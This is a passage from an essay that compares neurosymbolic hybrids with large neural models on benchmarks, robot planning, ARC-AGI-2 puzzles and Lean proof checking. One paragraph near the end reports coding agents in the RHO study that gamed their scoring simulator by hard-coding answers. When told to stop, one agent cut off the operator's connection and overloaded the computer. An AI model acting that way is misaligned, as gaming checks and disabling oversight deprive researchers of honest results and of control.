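| Common sense about time (TIMEDIAL) | 71.5 | +6.5 |
| Writing replies in a dialogue | 10.6 | −9.4 |
| Answering questions about 3D scenes | 67.0 | −10.5 |

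The hybrids score lower than the larger neural models on five of the seven tests, including one of the two tests of common sense. SLEER, the system tested on McTACO, adds rules about time to the training loss to correct for reporting bias, but this improved its score only marginally. The hybrid's lead on TIMEDIAL is doubtful because its score measures how often its top two answers are both correct, while GPT-3.5's score is ordinary accuracy.

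Some comparisons are also unfair to the hybrids. The neural system for detecting false news used more advanced vision models, and the hybrid for checking claims was trained on little data, while the system it was compared with could use unlabelled text. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a dialogue system whose rules helped it adapt to new subjects. As labelled data increased, a simpler network without the rules overtook it, which is the pattern Sutton describes.

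### Larger models replace the training, not the program

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, varied the size of the neural part while keeping a symbolic program in the system. They compared Scallop with general-purpose models that had no training for the task. Scallop, like DeepProbLog, trains a network through a program using only the final answers. They prompted the general-purpose models to extract the symbols, and a program then computed the answers.

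The smallest prompted models did worse than Scallop, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The largest models beat Scallop at answering questions about CLEVR's pictures and working out how two people in a story are related. Scallop stayed ahead at adding five handwritten digits and identifying leaves. Its lead on digits disappeared when Stein and colleagues added visual noise that left the digits readable, because its accuracy fell much more than the prompted models' did.

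Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered the story and picture questions directly, reasoning step by step. It did worse than when it only extracted the symbols for a program, and the gap in accuracy grew as the questions became more complex. So a large general model could often replace the specially trained network, but the program still helped. However, the program contained hand-written rules, and newer models that reason for longer may need it less.

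### Robots that plan and robots that imitate

In robotics, the neural alternative to a hybrid is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model with a hybrid on a simulated Tower of Hanoi. A robot arm had to move a stack of blocks to another platform without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

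The hybrid learns a symbolic description of the possible moves from demonstrations. A planner works out the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carry out each one. Duggan and colleagues compared the hybrid with π0, an openly available model that they trained further on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. One version of π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while another received a correct plan one step at a time.

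| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block puzzle | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block puzzle (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy, in megajoules | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, takes this as support for hybrids in which networks recognise patterns and classical methods do the planning. He describes the neural models as working fine on small versions of the puzzle and breaking down on larger ones. But 34% on the smallest version is hardly fine, and poor planning may not be the reason for it. Three blocks take seven moves. If a robot completes each move 87% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete all seven with a probability of

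0.87⁷ = 0.38

which is close to π0's result. The same calculation gives 0.93 for the hybrid. Clumsiness in single moves is therefore enough to explain most of the gap, and Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to inaccurate movements. The version with a correct plan did even worse. On the four-block puzzle, both versions seemed to repeat the movements they had learned for three blocks, one of them despite step-by-step instructions to do something else.

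The hybrid also needed only 50 demonstrations of stacking, while π0 had 300 recordings that included complete games. But people had labeled the transitions between states in the hybrid's demonstrations, and its planner received the starting position and the goal in symbolic form. The energy figures for π0 leave out its original training, so they understate its total energy use. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* calls the hybrid a proof of concept and says that it uses 5% of the neural model's energy in operation. The figures in the paper work out to about 8% for moving one block and 10% for the three-block puzzle.

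Duggan and colleagues also tested whether language models that accept images could replace the planner. Given pictures of the start and the goal, GPT-5 produced the best possible plan 84% of the time and an invalid one 16% of the time. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. Size clearly helped, but GPT-5 took about a minute per plan. A classical planner doesn't produce invalid plans if it has the right rules, start and goal.

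*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner on more varied tasks, many with real robots. The system uses a version of Google's Gemini to turn an instruction into a symbolic goal. For example, "Serve peanut butter crackers on each tray" becomes a statement that one packet is on the left tray and another is on the right. The planner then searches for movements that achieve the goal. In one scene, a soft drink can blocked every way of gripping a packet, so the planner moved the can first. The paper compares the system with π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model trained on 350 hours of robot demonstrations.

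| Kind of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, with no other objects in the way | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Picking the right object from clutter | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Understanding descriptions such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

TiPToP had no training on robot data, yet it did better than π0.5-DROID on everything except the simple tasks. But much of its common sense came from Gemini, which recognised the crackers and interpreted "each tray", and π0.5-DROID had no such help. The result favours combining a large neural model with a planner over using either alone, but it doesn't show that symbols can replace a large model. Of the 55 failures in a separate set of 173 trials, bad grips caused 31 and the planner caused only 5. TiPToP looks at the scene once and then carries out its whole plan, so it can't try again when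 an object slips.

Training on data from the test environment reversed the ranking. On MolmoSpaces, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, TiPToP succeeded 46.1% of the time, more than any other system without such training. A neural model trained on that data reached 60.1%.

Other robot studies found that a planner helped. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), symbolic search did much better than a vision-language model that planned directly, in tasks such as stacking blocks and working in a kitchen. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that openly available models with 4 to 27 billion weights, combined with a planner, outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images. Part of the advantage came from the planner's explicit rules for what each action requires and changes.

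### A neural model that writes the symbolic part

Neural robot models can also learn long tasks without a planner. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used trial and error to improve one such model on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. The model's success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.0% overall and from 17.3% to 97.6% on the longest tasks.

However, a model with a high score on LIBERO may do poorly when the tasks change slightly. A harder version, LIBERO-PRO, swaps the starting positions of objects or changes the instruction. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) reports that two well-known vision-language-action models trained on LIBERO scored 12.8% and 0% on LIBERO-PRO. The paper's own method, also called RHO, scored 45.0% without training on the changed tasks.

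RHO uses a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, to develop a robot's control program. The agent tries the program in a simulator, studies what went wrong and rewrites it, over dozens or hundreds of rounds. The finished program combines neural networks for recognising and gripping objects with ordinary code for deciding what to do. In these tests, the finished program ran without the language model.

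A stronger language model improved the symbolic part of this hybrid by writing a better program. On another benchmark, Robosuite, a single session with GPT-5.5 produced a program that succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 13% for the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. After 200 rounds, which cost $2,821, the GPT-5.5 program reached 70%. That was only slightly better than an earlier system's 68.3%, but the earlier system called a language model up to 66 times per attempt.

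A stricter symbolic format did not help. Qwen scored 18.1% when Elmaaroufi and colleagues made it write a finite-state machine (a program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them), and 35.0% when it could organise the code as it liked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that some of RHO's other comparisons between formats used different language models, but both of these results come from Qwen. The same paper finds that code does better than plans in words when a task involves numbers, geometry, control flow or search, but few everyday judgements about what someone meant involve any of these.

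### Unfamiliar puzzles at very different costs

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the system must apply that rule to a new grid. Large amounts of training data help less here because every puzzle has its own rule.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tried these puzzles without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, searches for the simplest programs that reproduce the examples. Simplicity matters because a program that only stored the example answers would reproduce them but be useless for a new grid. AlexNot guides its search with pattern-matchers based on ideas nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting.

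AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The two systems probably faced different puzzles, because ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on unpublished ones. But that difference is very unlikely to explain an 82-point gap.

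In a Kaggle contest where all entrants use the same limited hardware, AlexNot got through 240 puzzles in under five minutes, which left time to run the neural system that had won the previous year. Together the two systems scored 31.53%, which Case and Danger report is better than either alone. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Their result suggests that symbolic search is worth adding when the computing budget is very small, while GPT-6.2 Astra's score supports Sutton's prediction about larger budgets.

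### Why a proof checker works so well

Mathematics is the strongest example of a symbolic component helping a large model. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Belle and Marcus and Marra and colleagues both cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024 that combines a language model with Lean. A system of this kind works as follows:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean.
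2. The language model proposes a proof or the next step of one.
3. Lean accepts it or reports an error.
4. The model tries again, and developers can use the accepted proofs to train it further.

Lean's checker doesn't have to contribute any ideas about how to prove the theorem. It is useful because it rejects faulty proofs, so the model can afford to fail many times. Suppose the model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

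1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

and Lean will identify it. Now suppose that the checker wrongly accepts 2% of faulty proofs. On average it will accept the five correct proofs and about ten faulty ones, so two thirds of what it accepts will be wrong. More attempts will not improve that proportion.

Common sense has no checker like Lean, because nobody has defined exactly what makes a plan sensible. Each possible substitute has problems:

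- A vote among many attempts by the same model only shows which answer the model prefers. Most of the models in Wunderlich's car wash test would have voted unanimously to walk.
- People can judge the answers, but more than a quarter of those in Opper's poll chose to walk too, and people disagree more about social norms.
- Formal rules can check an answer exactly, but everyday rules have exceptions that their writers didn't foresee.
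- A simulator can check physical results. It could show that walking leaves the car at home, but someone would have to tell it that this counts as a failure.

RHO relied on a simulator as a check, but in early runs the coding agents looked for ways to score well without solving the tasks, for example by hard-coding answers for particular trials. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues told one agent to stop doing this, it cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer. The researchers then separated the agents from the program that scored them.

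Lean's guarantee also covers only the theorem as written. But mathematicians can use one statement for thousands of proof attempts, so they have time to check that it means what they intended. An assistant that gives everyday advice gets a new goal with almost every question, and the user usually leaves part of it unstated.

### Symbolic structure inside neural networks

A network may also develop something like symbols without a separate symbolic component. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the vectors (lists of numbers) that networks use to represent their input.

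A vector has to record how words are arranged as well as which words are present. Suppose "cats" has the vector (1, 0) and "dogs" has (0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the difference in meaning is lost. One solution is to give each role a vector too, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a small grid, and adding the grids keeps the two sentences apart:

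| Sentence | Sum of the grids (verb left out) |
|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 0 / 0, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0, 1 / 1, 0 |

McCoy and colleagues hypothesised that networks learn to do this on their own, with vectors of the form

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector for a word or other element, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, which can make the pattern impossible to see in the raw numbers.

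To test this, they fitted the formula to a network's vectors, replaced the originals with the formula's vectors, and ran the rest of the network. The output changed little or not at all, both in small networks trained on lists and in seven language models. The most detailed tests used GPT-OSS-20B on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

Editing a role also changed a model's behaviour. Moving "clever" from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" made the model behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject when it had been fitted only to sentences with the word in other positions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the same hypothesis and uses it to explain several existing methods for studying what networks represent.

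McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure is important for intelligent behaviour, since networks learn it even when nobody builds it in. Advocates of hybrids can cite this as evidence that the structure matters, while advocates of scaling can reply that training is enough to produce it. The results weaken one argument for separate symbolic components, namely that a network cannot represent who did what to whom.

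Other arguments for separate components still hold. The formula describes how a network encodes its input, but the rest of the network must still compute the answer, and nothing guarantees that it will apply a rule every time. A developer also cannot add an exception by editing a line of text, as they could in a rule base. McCoy and colleagues did not test common sense, where errors often occur because the model fails to use information it already has.
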